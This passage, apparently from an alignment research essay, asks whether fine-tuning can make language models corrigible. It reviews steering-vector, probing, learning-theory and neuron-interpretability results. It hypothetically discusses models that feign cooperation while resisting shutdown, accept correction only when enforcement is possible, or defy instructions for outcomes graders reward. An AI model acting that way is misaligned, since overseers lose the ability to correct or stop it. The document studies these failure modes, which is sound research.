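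Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 represented the instruction. Jiang and colleagues split the variation in the models' activations into components. In π0.5, from the second layer on, all 12 components depended more on the scene and less on the named object after fine-tuning. The object took up less of the representation but remained just as easy to probe. Kutluozen and colleagues found something similar in simulated networks, where probe accuracy was a poor indicator of how prominent a quantity was.

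These are narrow policies fine-tuned on repetitive demonstrations. A language model is trained on far more varied text, which includes many more cases where one rival feature appears without the other. But the training data for corrigibility could easily be repetitive in the same way, if every example of a correction is a polite request from a developer to a chatbot.

### Steering without a readable answer

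Behaviour can also depend on something that a standard readout misses. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are steering vectors for whole tasks, such as naming a country's capital or making a word plural. To build one, Nadaf averaged a model's activations over 15 prompts with worked examples of the task and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples should make the model do the task.

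Nadaf compared steering with the logit lens, a readout that feeds an intermediate layer's activations directly into the model's own output layer. The lens counted as successful if it ranked the right answer among its top ten candidates for more than 10% of prompts, and steering if it produced the right answer for more than 10%. Across 12 tasks and six models, both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations. Steering alone succeeded in ten. The lens alone succeeded in only three, although Nadaf had expected this to be the common case.

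The largest gap was for naming a word's first letter in an instruction-tuned Llama model, where steering scored 0.96 and the lens 0.05. I think these scores overstate the gap, because steering got credit if the right letter appeared anywhere in the model's first three tokens (words or word fragments), where a single letter can turn up by luck, while the lens had to pick out the answer's own token. A small neural network trained as a probe also recovered the letter fairly often, with a top-ten score of 0.49, so the information was present in a form that the output layer could not decode.

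Capital cities in the base model provide firmer evidence, because the name of a capital is unlikely to appear by accident. Steering scored 0.88, the trained probe 0.40 and the lens 0.06, so the probe again did better than the lens.

In five of the ten combinations, every decoder Nadaf tried failed, but three of those five involved naming an object's colour. There are so few common colours that a control probe trained on shuffled labels scored at least 0.88. That left almost no room to detect real information, so the failures on colour are only weak evidence that the information is absent.

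Nadaf interprets a function vector as an instruction rather than an answer. When Nadaf passed the vectors themselves through the output layer, even those that steered best mostly came out as unrelated word fragments. The vectors also tended to work best when added at early layers, which leaves many later layers to carry out the instruction. This interpretation fits the results well, but it limits what they show about linear decodability. The logit lens is a single fixed readout of the answer, and the task itself may well be linearly decodable, since a function vector is a difference between two groups of activations, just like the simplest kind of probe. The results do show that the model's output layer is not a complete guide to what can influence its behaviour.

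### When steering works

For concepts that come down to a particular next word, the output layer turns out to be a good guide. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the logit lens ranks the correct next token first at each layer, and took the best layer's score as the concept's accessibility. Billa then steered the model towards one of the answers and recorded how much more likely it became. Over 24 concept families, each with two possible answers, the rank correlation between accessibility and the largest steering effect was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures put the concepts in exactly the same order.)

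The explanation is mostly linear algebra. Let C be the operation that turns activations h into scores for each possible next token. If C is roughly linear, then adding a vector d gives

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

so steering raises the score of the intended word to the extent that C(d) does. Accessibility measures whether the concept is already laid out in a way that C can read.

A trained probe's accuracy does not measure whether a concept guides behaviour. In one model, Billa fitted logistic regression probes that scored above 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. Steering prompts about London towards "Paris" worked at layer 22 of that model, where the lens sometimes decoded the answer, but had no effect at layer 13, the middle layer practitioners usually choose.

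The correlation partly reflects concepts with almost no accessibility and almost no steering effect. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stays at 0.84 or higher in three others. Billa also tested only single-token answers. Corrigibility is probably more like one of Nadaf's tasks, an instruction that later layers would have to apply to whatever situation comes up. Low accessibility through the output layer would therefore not be strong evidence that steering corrigibility would fail.

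For broader behaviours, what matters seems to be how cleanly the examples separate. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used 38 multiple-choice datasets about personality, truthfulness and safety. They defined steerability as how fast a model's preference for the target answer rises as the vector gets stronger, and compared it with a signal-to-noise ratio:

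SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positives + total variance of negatives)

where μ is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. The correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each of six models, and it survived controls for layer and dataset. In an artificial setting where the true direction was known, a high ratio mostly meant that the difference of averages had recovered it.

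This is compatible with Billa's finding that steering can be useless even when a probe is near-perfect. A probe can reach high accuracy by combining thousands of small differences, whereas the ratio is high only if the two groups are far apart compared with the spread within each. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, likewise found that two things predict more reliable steering: better separation along the steering direction, and closer agreement among the individual differences that are averaged. Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

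Overall success rates for steering can be low. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, steered three small models towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to speaking as a caring peer, and had another model judge 1.4 million responses. Depending on the model and method, 11% to 23% of responses succeeded, meaning they showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. As the steering vector gets stronger, responses first miss the concept, then show it, then become incoherent. The useful range of strengths varies greatly between concepts, and no single setting works for all of them. The averages include many strengths that were too weak or too strong, so a careful user would do better.

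*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on two sizes of the open model Gemma 2, using 500 concepts for each layer tested. Prompting controlled the output best, fine-tuning came second, and most steering methods did worse than both. For detecting concepts, the simple difference of averages was among the best methods. Good detection therefore did not mean equally good control, which fits Bajwa and Poesio's finding that the best vector for detection is often not the best for control.

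The fine-tuning result gives the inference some support. With only 72 positive examples per concept, Wu and colleagues' fine-tuned models expressed the concepts on new instructions better than most steered models did. But the benchmark tested whether a topic such as the Golden Gate Bridge appeared in a reply, not whether the model had adopted that concept over another concept that fitted the same examples.

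### Existence and selection

Defenders of the inference can answer the evidence of unreliability by pointing out that one success is enough. If some vector v reliably makes a model behave corrigibly, engineers can write it into the weights. Suppose a layer computes its activations as Wx + b, where x is its input, W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants called the bias. Steering adds v, and

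(Wx + b) + v = Wx + (b + v)

so replacing b with b + v has the same effect on every input, for as long as nobody changes it. If the layer has no bias, engineers can add one. In Llama-3.1-8B, this means setting 4,096 numbers in a model with about eight billion. A corrigible version of the model would then exist very close to the original.

Gradient descent can find vectors of this kind. One method in Wu and colleagues' comparison freezes the model and trains only the vector to make the example responses more probable. Since training the vector alone can work, ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, might seem certain to work better.

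A successful steering vector proves that a solution exists, at least for the behaviour and situations tested. Training all the weights might not select that solution, because it makes other solutions available too. Even when only the vector is trained, it is optimised only to make the examples likely. If agreeableness explains the examples as well as corrigibility does, the vector may capture agreeableness.

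A small calculation shows how little a model may learn to rely on a concept it already represents. Suppose a model has two activations. One is +1 when accepting a request would be corrigible and −1 when it would not. The other is +3 when accepting would please the user and −3 when it would not. Both are trivially decodable. The model outputs a weighted sum of the two, which should be +1 when both are positive and −1 when both are negative. In training, they always have the same sign.

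The weights (1, 0) solve the training task perfectly using corrigibility alone, and a researcher could set them by hand. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) does something else. Each step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its activation, so the second weight always grows three times as fast as the first, and training ends at (0.1, 0.3). These weights also fit every training example:

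0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1

Corrigibility contributes 0.1 of that output and pleasing the user contributes 0.9. When accepting would be corrigible but would not please the user, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the model declines. The hand-set weights would have given +1.

The example shows that training can end up somewhere other than a known corrigible solution even when both concepts are perfectly decodable. The outcome depends on how the two concepts compare, and a probe or steering vector for only one of them doesn't measure that. The sizes 1 and 3 are invented, and a real network is far more complicated, so the example isn't evidence that pleasing the user is the stronger signal in an actual language model.

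Something similar happens in real networks trained on partly wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained image classifiers after randomly reassigning between 20% and 100% of the labels. Networks trained this way typically learn the real categories first and then memorise the errors, so their accuracy on new images rises and then falls.

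Ketha and Ramaswamy built a simple linear classifier from the last layer's activations, using the same corrupted labels. For each category, they found the direction in which its training examples mainly pointed, then assigned new images to the category whose direction matched best. In many networks, this classifier was more accurate on new images than the network itself. When they copied the directions into the network's final weights, the network's accuracy rose to match the classifier's in most cases, without further training. The main exception was ResNet-18, the most modern design they tested, where the edit often didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy.

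The training data could therefore have given the network better final weights than the ones it learned. A logistic regression probe trained on the same corrupted labels also did worse than the hand-built classifier in most layers, particularly when many labels were wrong. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that this is because logistic regression, like the network, tries to fit the training labels, including the wrong ones.

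The parallel with corrigibility is only partial. Here the objective rewarded fitting the errors, whereas in the toy example the two solutions scored equally well. But rewards for corrigible behaviour would contain errors too. If graders sometimes give high marks to a reply that sounds cooperative but quietly keeps the system running, the corrigible weights do not earn the most reward, however easy they would be to write in by hand.

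The corrigible solution in the defenders' reply also may not exist in such a simple form. A bias adds the same vector to every input, so one that favours compliance could make a model obey even the stranger who asks it to disable its off-switch. Later layers can respond to the same vector differently in different contexts, so a bias might still work, but testing it only on requests from legitimate developers would not show whether it also makes the model obey strangers.

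Many different vectors can also appear to work equally well. Braun found that different styles of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and Nadaf cites earlier work that found more than 800 nearly perpendicular vectors that induced the same behaviour. Different vectors might get a model to accept shutdown in a test by making it agreeable, passive, or pessimistic about its own abilities.

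Even if the right vector were written into the weights as part of the bias, further training could change it. If engineers then trained the model to finish long tasks, and accepting interruptions lowered its score, gradient descent could reduce the vector's effect or work around it in later layers.

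## Description length, number of examples and training effort

Harms's case for corrigibility as a training target depends on corrigibility being simple. The hope that fine-tuning will pick a concept the model already has over a more complicated substitute also depends on that concept being simple. But "simple" can mean that a concept takes few bits to specify (its description length), that a learner needs few examples to identify it (its sample complexity), or that an optimiser needs few steps to learn it. The same concept can be very low on one of these measures and extremely high on another.

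### From bits to examples

Suppose a learner has a list of rules for telling corrigible replies from incorrigible ones. Each rule takes at most L bits to write down, so the list has at most 2^L entries. The learner receives m labelled examples and returns any rule that fits them all.

Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a share ε of cases. A bad rule fits one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). Even if nearly every rule on the list is bad, the chance that at least one bad rule fits everything is at most 2^L × e^(−εm). Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives

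m = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Kanade (2017) proves the bound this way in *Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor*. With L = 100 bits and ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is (69.3 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 1,450 examples. Each further bit adds about 14 examples.

The proof assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from the same distribution, that every label is correct, that the right rule is on the list, and that the learner searches the list. Fine-tuning a language model on examples of corrigible behaviour could violate all four assumptions.

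The proof also depends only on the number of rules. A list of 2^100 extremely long programs would have the same guarantee if it were fixed before anyone saw the data. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* accepts the theorem but objects to treating it as a proof of Occam's razor, because the razor is about which explanation is true, while the theorem is about performance on new data. This distinction matters for corrigibility because a rule that detects agreeableness, and disagrees with corrigibility in 1% of cases, would easily meet an error limit of 5%.

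Description length also depends on the language used. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) restates the standard result that the length of the shortest program for something differs between two programming languages by at most a constant, which is the same for everything described. The constant can be huge. If one "language" is English and the other is the set of activations inside Llama-3.1-8B, a translation might need a good part of the model, whose eight billion weights take 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. We can therefore infer very little about corrigibility's length relative to a particular network from the fact that it fits in an English sentence.

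### A short rule that is hard to find

Parity is the standard example of a rule that is short but hard to learn. Each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the label indicates whether the number of 1s in ten fixed, secret positions is odd or even.

There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose ten positions from 100, so naming the right choice takes about 44 bits. With ε = δ = 0.05, the Occam bound gives about 670 examples for a learner that tries every choice. But 49 are enough, because any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, so each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. The concept is therefore very simple as measured by description length and number of examples.

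The difficulty arises when a learner works from averages. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) surveys the statistical-query model, in which the learner never sees individual examples. Instead, it requests the average of some quantity over the data, such as how often the label is "odd" when the third bit is 1, and gets an answer that may be off by up to a tolerance τ. The statistical-query dimension of a set of rules is the largest number d such that the set contains d rules whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in size. Any two different parities have zero correlation on random bits, so here d is the total number of parities in the set, 1.7 × 10^13.

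The lower bound, as Reyzin states it, is that a learner whose tolerance is never smaller than τ must make at least

(dτ² − 1) / 2

queries to learn the set with accuracy at least τ. (Accuracy here means correlation with the right answer, so even a slightly useful guess counts.) With a tolerance of 0.01, that is about 870 million queries.

To see why, suppose each query is for the correlation between some guess and the label. The squared correlations of any one guess with a family of mutually uncorrelated parities add up to at most 1. A guess can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more, in either direction, with at most 10,000 of them. For all the others, "zero" is an acceptable answer, so that answer eliminates at most 10,000 of the 17 trillion candidates.

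The bound disappears if the answers are precise enough, with τ below about 2.4 × 10^−7. But estimating an average that precisely from random examples takes on the order of 1/τ² examples, again about 17 trillion. The bound is consistent with the figure of 49 examples. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) states explicitly that a high statistical-query dimension limits how fast such a learner can run, not how many examples are needed to determine the answer.

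How far this carries over to neural networks depends on how they are trained. Feldman (2016), in *A General Characterization of the Statistical Query Complexity*, counts a broad range of methods as statistical-query algorithms, most notably convex optimisation techniques. Gradient descent on large batches is at least close to a statistical-query algorithm, because each step uses an average over examples, which has some sampling error. Training on one example at a time with very precise arithmetic is not strictly covered, because a single example's gradient isn't an average.

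The bound does not apply to Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an equation, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, about which positions belong to the secret set. About 105 random examples give enough independent equations with a probability of at least 95%, and solving them takes roughly a million operations on single bits. The method works because it uses each example exactly, but this also makes it sensitive to wrong labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about five of the 105 equations are false, and elimination will usually return a wrong answer or no solution. Reyzin reports a widespread belief that no efficient algorithm can learn parities in general from noisy labels.

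Some short rules probably have no efficient learner. A pseudorandom generator, for example, is a short program that stretches a secret seed into a long string of bits. As Finzi and colleagues explain, no learner that runs in reasonable (polynomial) time can tell a strong generator's output from coin tosses or predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. Cryptographers have not proved that such generators exist, but much of cryptography assumes that they do.

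### What a better representation changes

Suppose pretraining has added a 101st activation that encodes the parity as +1 when the count is odd and −1 when it is even. The rule is then linear, with one nonzero weight on that activation and zeros elsewhere. Specifying which of the 101 activations to use takes seven bits. If a linear classifier starts from zero weights, its average gradient is zero for the weights on the 100 original bits and large for the weight on the new activation, so its first step on a large batch is in almost exactly the right direction.

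This is the best mathematical argument for inferring trainability from decodability. The hard part was building the feature. If pretraining has already produced a feature for corrigibility, fine-tuning might need only a few examples and a few steps to make the model corrigible. It might need equally few to make the model agreeable, if pretraining has produced a feature for agreeableness too.

A learner can also make the search for a rule easier by using a larger set of features, but it then needs more examples. In Kanade's example, a rule consists of three lists of conditions, and the label is "yes" if every condition on at least one list holds. With 100 yes-or-no facts, such a rule takes at most 600 bits, and the Occam bound gives about 8,400 examples. But finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient general method. The learner can instead use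 a larger family of rules that includes all of these and is easy to search. Rules in that family take up to eight million bits, and the same bound gives about 110 million examples. Kanade points out that this suggests a trade-off between computing time and number of examples, but doesn't prove that no better method exists. Pretraining is valuable when it supplies the few right features, rather than just a large number of them.

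In the earlier off-switch example, a reply is corrigible if the assistant complies with someone who has the authority to ask or refuses someone who doesn't. This is a parity problem over two facts, whether the request is legitimate and whether the reply complies. If half of all requests are legitimate and half of the replies comply, independently of each other, neither fact alone predicts whether a reply is corrigible, so a learner has to combine them. If the model represents 65,536 such facts, naming the right pair takes 31 bits and the Occam bound gives about 490 examples, but a learner that looks for one informative fact at a time will not find any.

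In realistic training data, the averages would contain a clear signal, but it would point to obedience, which is arguably worse than having no signal. If 90% of the people who ask for a correction are entitled to it, then "comply" is the right answer 90% of the time.

### Directions and pointers

A linear rule can also be very long. At eight bits for each of its 4,096 weights, a probe's direction in Llama-3.1-8B takes 32,768 bits to write down. If the concept is instead one entry in a fixed dictionary of 65,536 features, a 16-bit number identifies it. The Occam bound turns these lengths into very different numbers of examples:

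| How the rule picks out the concept | Bits | Examples (ε = δ = 0.05) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One feature from a dictionary of 65,536 | 16 | about 280 |
| Ten neurons from 459,000, with an 8-bit weight for each | 270 | about 3,800 |
| A hundred such neurons | 2,700 | about 37,500 |
| A direction of 4,096 numbers at 8 bits | 32,768 | about 454,000 |

Picking out a concept from a dictionary of features takes few bits only because pretraining has already learned the dictionary. The dictionary must also include the concept and be fixed before anyone looks at the fine-tuning examples.

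Interpretability researchers have long disagreed about whether real language models contain usable pointers. The obvious candidates are neurons, the hidden units in each layer's MLP block. A neuron computes a single number, and the model adds that number times a fixed vector to the activations that pass from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, so it takes 19 bits to name one. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned version. This neuron pushes the output towards "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is a question about who wrote one of the Gospels. Its output vector has 4,096 entries and would take far more bits to write out, but "layer 28, neuron 2760" specifies the same vector in 19 bits.

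In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the long-standing view that each neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make such pointers mostly worthless. The leading explanation for the mixing was superposition, the idea that a network short of neurons uses the same ones for unrelated features. Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for this. From preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the 90% depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored.

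Other measurements support this. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into a dictionary. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few specialised blocks called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Given a short description of what a neuron does, another model could also tell passages that make the neuron fire from random text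 with 95% accuracy.

A good pointer may pick out something other than the concept one wants. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they write. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Part 1 also confirms that facts are spread over many neurons, although these neurons tend to represent related things. If corrigibility is spread out in the same way, the second and third rows of the table are better guides than the first.

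Larger models also use more neurons per token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything that goes into predicting a token, so they don't show how many neurons a single concept needs. They still make it less likely that a large model keeps each concept in one place.

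Part of the disagreement may come from looking at different parts of the network. Linsefors (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running activations that layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. Researchers usually fit probes to the residual stream. A concept could then have a short address elsewhere in the model even if a probe finds a dense direction for it.

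None of this work has identified a neuron for corrigibility. If there is one, there is probably also one for deference or for apology, and its address is also 19 bits long. Gradient descent adjusts many weights a little at a time rather than searching through a list of addresses, so a different bound is more informative for it.

### Why some dense directions are quick to learn

Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe worked on new examples after training on about 490, far fewer than the Occam bound of 454,000. The bound is an upper limit on the number of examples needed in the worst case, and it doesn't account for how far apart the two groups of examples are.

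The classic result that takes this into account concerns the perceptron, a learning rule from the 1950s. It starts with all weights at zero and goes through the examples one by one. Whenever the current weights misclassify an example, it adds the example's activations to the weights if the label is positive and subtracts them if the label is negative. Suppose that no example's list of activations has a length greater than R, and that some direction u, of length 1, separates the two groups with a margin of γ, meaning that every example lies on its correct side at a distance of at least γ from the boundary. Then the perceptron makes at most

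(R / γ)²

mistakes, however many examples it sees.

In the proof, each mistake increases the dot product of the weights with u by at least γ, so after k mistakes it is at least kγ. Each mistake also increases the squared length of the weights by at most R², because the example was on the wrong side, so after k mistakes the length is at most R√k. A dot product with a vector of length 1 can't exceed the length of the weights, so kγ ≤ R√k, and therefore k ≤ (R/γ)².

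The limit on the perceptron's mistakes does not depend on the number of activations. If the margin is a tenth of R, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes, whether there are 40 activations or four million. If we run it through m fresh examples and pick at random one of the weight settings it used along the way, the expected error of that setting is at most 100/m, so 2,000 examples bring it down to at most 5%. With a margin of a thousandth of R, the limit is a million mistakes, which is too high to be useful.

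So a concept can be perfectly decodable and still slow to learn if the groups are barely separated. This fits the earlier evidence that the distance between two groups, relative to their spread, predicted steering success better than probe accuracy did.

The margin bound guarantees that the perceptron will find a direction that separates the examples, but it need not be the intended one. In the toy model from the previous section, the activation for corrigibility is ±1, the one for pleasing the user is ±3, and their signs always agree in training. R² is 1 + 9 = 10. Corrigibility alone separates the examples with a margin of 1, so the bound allows ten mistakes, while pleasing the user has a margin of 3, which lowers the bound to one. The perceptron makes a single mistake, and its weights are then (1, 3) whether that mistake was on a positive or a negative example. Gradient descent reached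 the same mixture, with three times as much weight on pleasing the user as on corrigibility.

### Measuring the cost of a concept in a real model

A wide margin also means that the weights don't have to be precise, since slightly different directions separate the groups just as well. Eight bits per weight is then far too many. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov turn this into a measurement. Instead of a probe's accuracy, they report how many bits it takes to transmit the labels.

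Imagine that Alice knows the activations and the labels for a set of replies, while Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them have a probe that gives the correct label a probability q, Alice can send that label in −log₂ q bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. But Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start. The online code solves this by having them train one together:

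1. Alice sends the first few labels with no compression, at one bit each for a yes-or-no concept.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same starting point, on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block, and they go back to the second step with more labels.

This invented example has 16 replies, sent in blocks of two, two, four and eight. The figures in brackets are the probabilities the current probe gives each correct label.

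| Replies | Bits with model A | Bits with model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 2.00 (no probe yet) | 2.00 (no probe yet) |
| 3–4 | 0.64 (0.80) | 2.00 (0.50) |
| 5–8 | 0.30 (0.95) | 2.95 (0.60) |
| 9–16 | 0.59 (0.95) | 0.59 (0.95) |
| Total | 3.53 | 7.54 |

The two probes are equally good on the last eight replies, so their final accuracy alone would show no difference between the models. The code for model B is more than twice as long because its probe needed more examples to become as accurate. If each final probe would also give the first eight labels a probability of 0.95, sending all 16 labels with it would take 1.18 bits. The remaining 2.35 bits for A and 6.36 for B are an estimate of the number of bits needed to specify the probe itself.

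Voita and Titov measured online code length on the random-label control that Hewitt and Liang had designed for ELMo. On the model's lowest layer, a neural-network probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Taken at face value, this would mean that the layer encodes random labels better than parts of speech. The online code, however, was shorter for the real labels (173 kilobits) than for the random ones (302 kilobits). They repeated the comparison with ten different probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the random labels never had the shorter code.

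They also used a second method, the variational code, in which Alice does send the probe's weights but uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values hardly matter. The two methods gave closely matching results. The second method also deletes units that the probe doesn't need. In the probes for real parts of speech, between 33 and 75 units remained in each of the two hidden layers, compared with between 137 and 481 in the probes for random labels.

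Immer and colleagues reach a similar measure from a different starting point. They argue that people want a pretrained representation to let a model learn a task from less data, so probing should measure the representation's inductive bias for the task, meaning how strongly it favours the right answers before any labels come in. They treat a representation and a type of probe as one model and compute what statisticians call the evidence, which is the probability that this model assigns to the actual labels, averaged over all the settings the probe could have started with.

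The evidence can be higher for a probe that can produce fewer labellings, as long as the correct one is among them. Suppose ten replies each have one of two labels. A flexible probe that is equally likely to produce any of the 1,024 possible labellings gives the correct one a probability of 1/1,024. A more restricted probe that is equally likely to produce any of only eight labellings, including the correct one, gives it 1/8. Both can fit the data perfectly, but encoding the labels takes ten bits with the first probe and three with the second. A probe that cannot produce the correct labelling gives it a probability of zero, so it does worse than either.

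By this measure, random representations did not beat pretrained ones on any of Immer and colleagues' 28 tasks. They also criticise equating "a linear probe can read it" with "it is easy to extract". In some cases a small neural network has higher evidence than a linear probe, because its better fit to the labels outweighs the penalty for its extra flexibility.

Code length is a clearly better measure of trainability than accuracy because it counts the effort of learning, but the learner is still a probe on a frozen network. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared code length with performance after fine-tuning in a family of small language models pretrained on between one million and about 30 billion words. Grammatical and semantic features became easy to decode long before the models could learn to do much with them. Most of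 the drop in code length for these features had occurred by 100 million words, while fine-tuned performance on language-understanding tasks improved fastest beyond a billion words and was mostly still rising at 30 billion.

The code length for a single concept also doesn't show which of two competing concepts a model will learn. If corrigibility and agreeableness give the same label to every training example, their code lengths on that data are equal by definition, because the labels to be sent are identical. A researcher would need to compare the two code lengths on separate data where the concepts give different labels.

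### Learners with limited computing time

Finzi and colleagues combine the two quantities discussed so far, bits and computation. Among programs that run within a time limit, they look for the one that gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the program and whatever it fails to predict. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure a learner with that much time can extract. The length of the unpredicted part is the data's time-bounded entropy, the amount that looks random to that learner. A pseudorandom string has almost no epiplexity and high time-bounded entropy, even though a short program with the right seed prints it exactly. Training a network on the data gives a rough estimate of epiplexity, which is the area between the network's loss curve and its final loss. This is close to what the online code does for a probe.

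A learner with limited time may also need a longer program than the one that generated the data. Conway's Game of Life has very short rules that an observer with unlimited time could run, but an observer with less time does better to learn the kinds of objects that appear, such as gliders, and how each of them moves. Finzi and colleagues use this example to argue that models can learn more structure than the process that generated their data contains.

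The same reasoning suggests a problem for corrigibility, though this extrapolates from their argument and they did not test it. The rule "Avoid whatever would reduce your developers' ability to correct you" is short, but applying it means predicting how an action will affect that ability, which can take a lot of computation. A model that has to answer quickly may do better in training by relying on several easily computed signs, such as an apologetic tone or the word "shutdown", than by applying the short rule. It would then be relying on those signs because its computing time is limited, not because it lacks the concept.

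Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task. Li (2026), in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*, built a case where this distinction matters. Two synthetic datasets each combined a background pattern with a short sequence that could reveal the answer to a later question. The first had a richer background but included the sequence in only 10% of examples, while the second had a simpler background and included it in 95%. A score for total learned structure ranked the first dataset higher in all three runs, but in two of them a probe tested on altered backgrounds did better with the second. Li's score is mostly the model's best loss, a much cruder measure than epiplexity, but the result still seems to show that the frequency of the relevant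 signal in the training data mattered more than the total structure learned.

### When the examples do not decide

Suppose that corrigibility and agreeableness give different answers on a share p of the training distribution. The chance that m random examples include none of these discriminating cases is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm), the same step as in the proof of the Occam bound. It falls to 5% when

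m = ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p

If the two concepts differ on one example in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 examples for a 95% chance of including at least one on which they differ.

Those 3,000 examples are enough to rule out one particular rival if the learner drops a rule after a single conflict. Ruling out every wrong rule of up to 100 bits that errs on at least 0.1% of examples takes about 72,000 examples, by the Occam bound with ε = 0.001. Gradient descent doesn't drop a rule after one conflict, because it reduces the average loss, and one example among 3,000 contributes very little to that average. For a 95% chance of at least ten discriminating examples, the developer needs about 15,700 examples.

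Labelling errors make this harder. If 1% of labels are wrong, a set of 100,000 examples with 100 discriminating cases also contains about 1,000 errors, so a model that ignores the discriminating cases looks much like one that sensibly ignores noise. The errors may also be systematic. In Potham and Harms's pantry case, many graders would probably reward the agent that donated the food against instructions. If graders do this consistently, the discriminating examples favour the wrong concept, and collecting more of them makes the model more likely to learn it.

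Developers can write discriminating examples on purpose instead of sampling at random. If these examples make up a fifth of the data, 3/p is 15. This takes little effort, but it works only for rivals that somebody has thought of and can write examples about.

When p is zero, no number of examples m from the same source can distinguish the two rules, because both fit all the data and earn the same reward. This may be hard to avoid for some rival rules, such as "accept correction when the people asking could enforce it anyway". During training, the people asking can always enforce correction, because the developers control the computer and the weights. An invented scenario in which the overseers have lost control would separate this rule from corrigibility only if the model treated the scenario as real. Otherwise, which rule the model learns depends on its starting weights, its representations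 and the optimiser.

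## Controlled fine-tuning experiments on competing features

When two rules fit the same training examples, researchers can find out which one a model learns by fine-tuning it on those examples and testing it on cases where the rules give different answers. Much of this work grew out of a puzzle about BERT, a language model Google released in 2018.

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, asked why a model would rely on the weaker of two features when both can be decoded from its activations. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Given "the lawyer followed the judge", the model predicted that "the judge followed the lawyer" was also true, apparently because every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. Word overlap was an imperfect guide in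 the training data, where 90% of the examples with overlap had the label "follows". Yet probes could read semantic roles, such as who follows and who is followed, from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy.

### A target, a rival and the evidence between them

Lovering and colleagues reduced the problem to two yes-or-no features of a sentence. The target feature always determines the label. The competing feature usually accompanies the target feature in training but may not do so elsewhere. Their training sets contained examples with both features, with neither, and with only the competing feature. The two features predict different labels only in the last group, so that group's share of the training set measures the evidence against relying on the competing feature.

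The hypothesis was that a model needs less of this evidence when the target is easy to extract compared with the rival:

relative extractability = MDL(competing feature) / MDL(target feature)

Here MDL (minimum description length) is the length of Voita and Titov's online code, which is shorter for features that are easier to learn. A ratio above 1 therefore means the target feature is easier to learn than the competing one.

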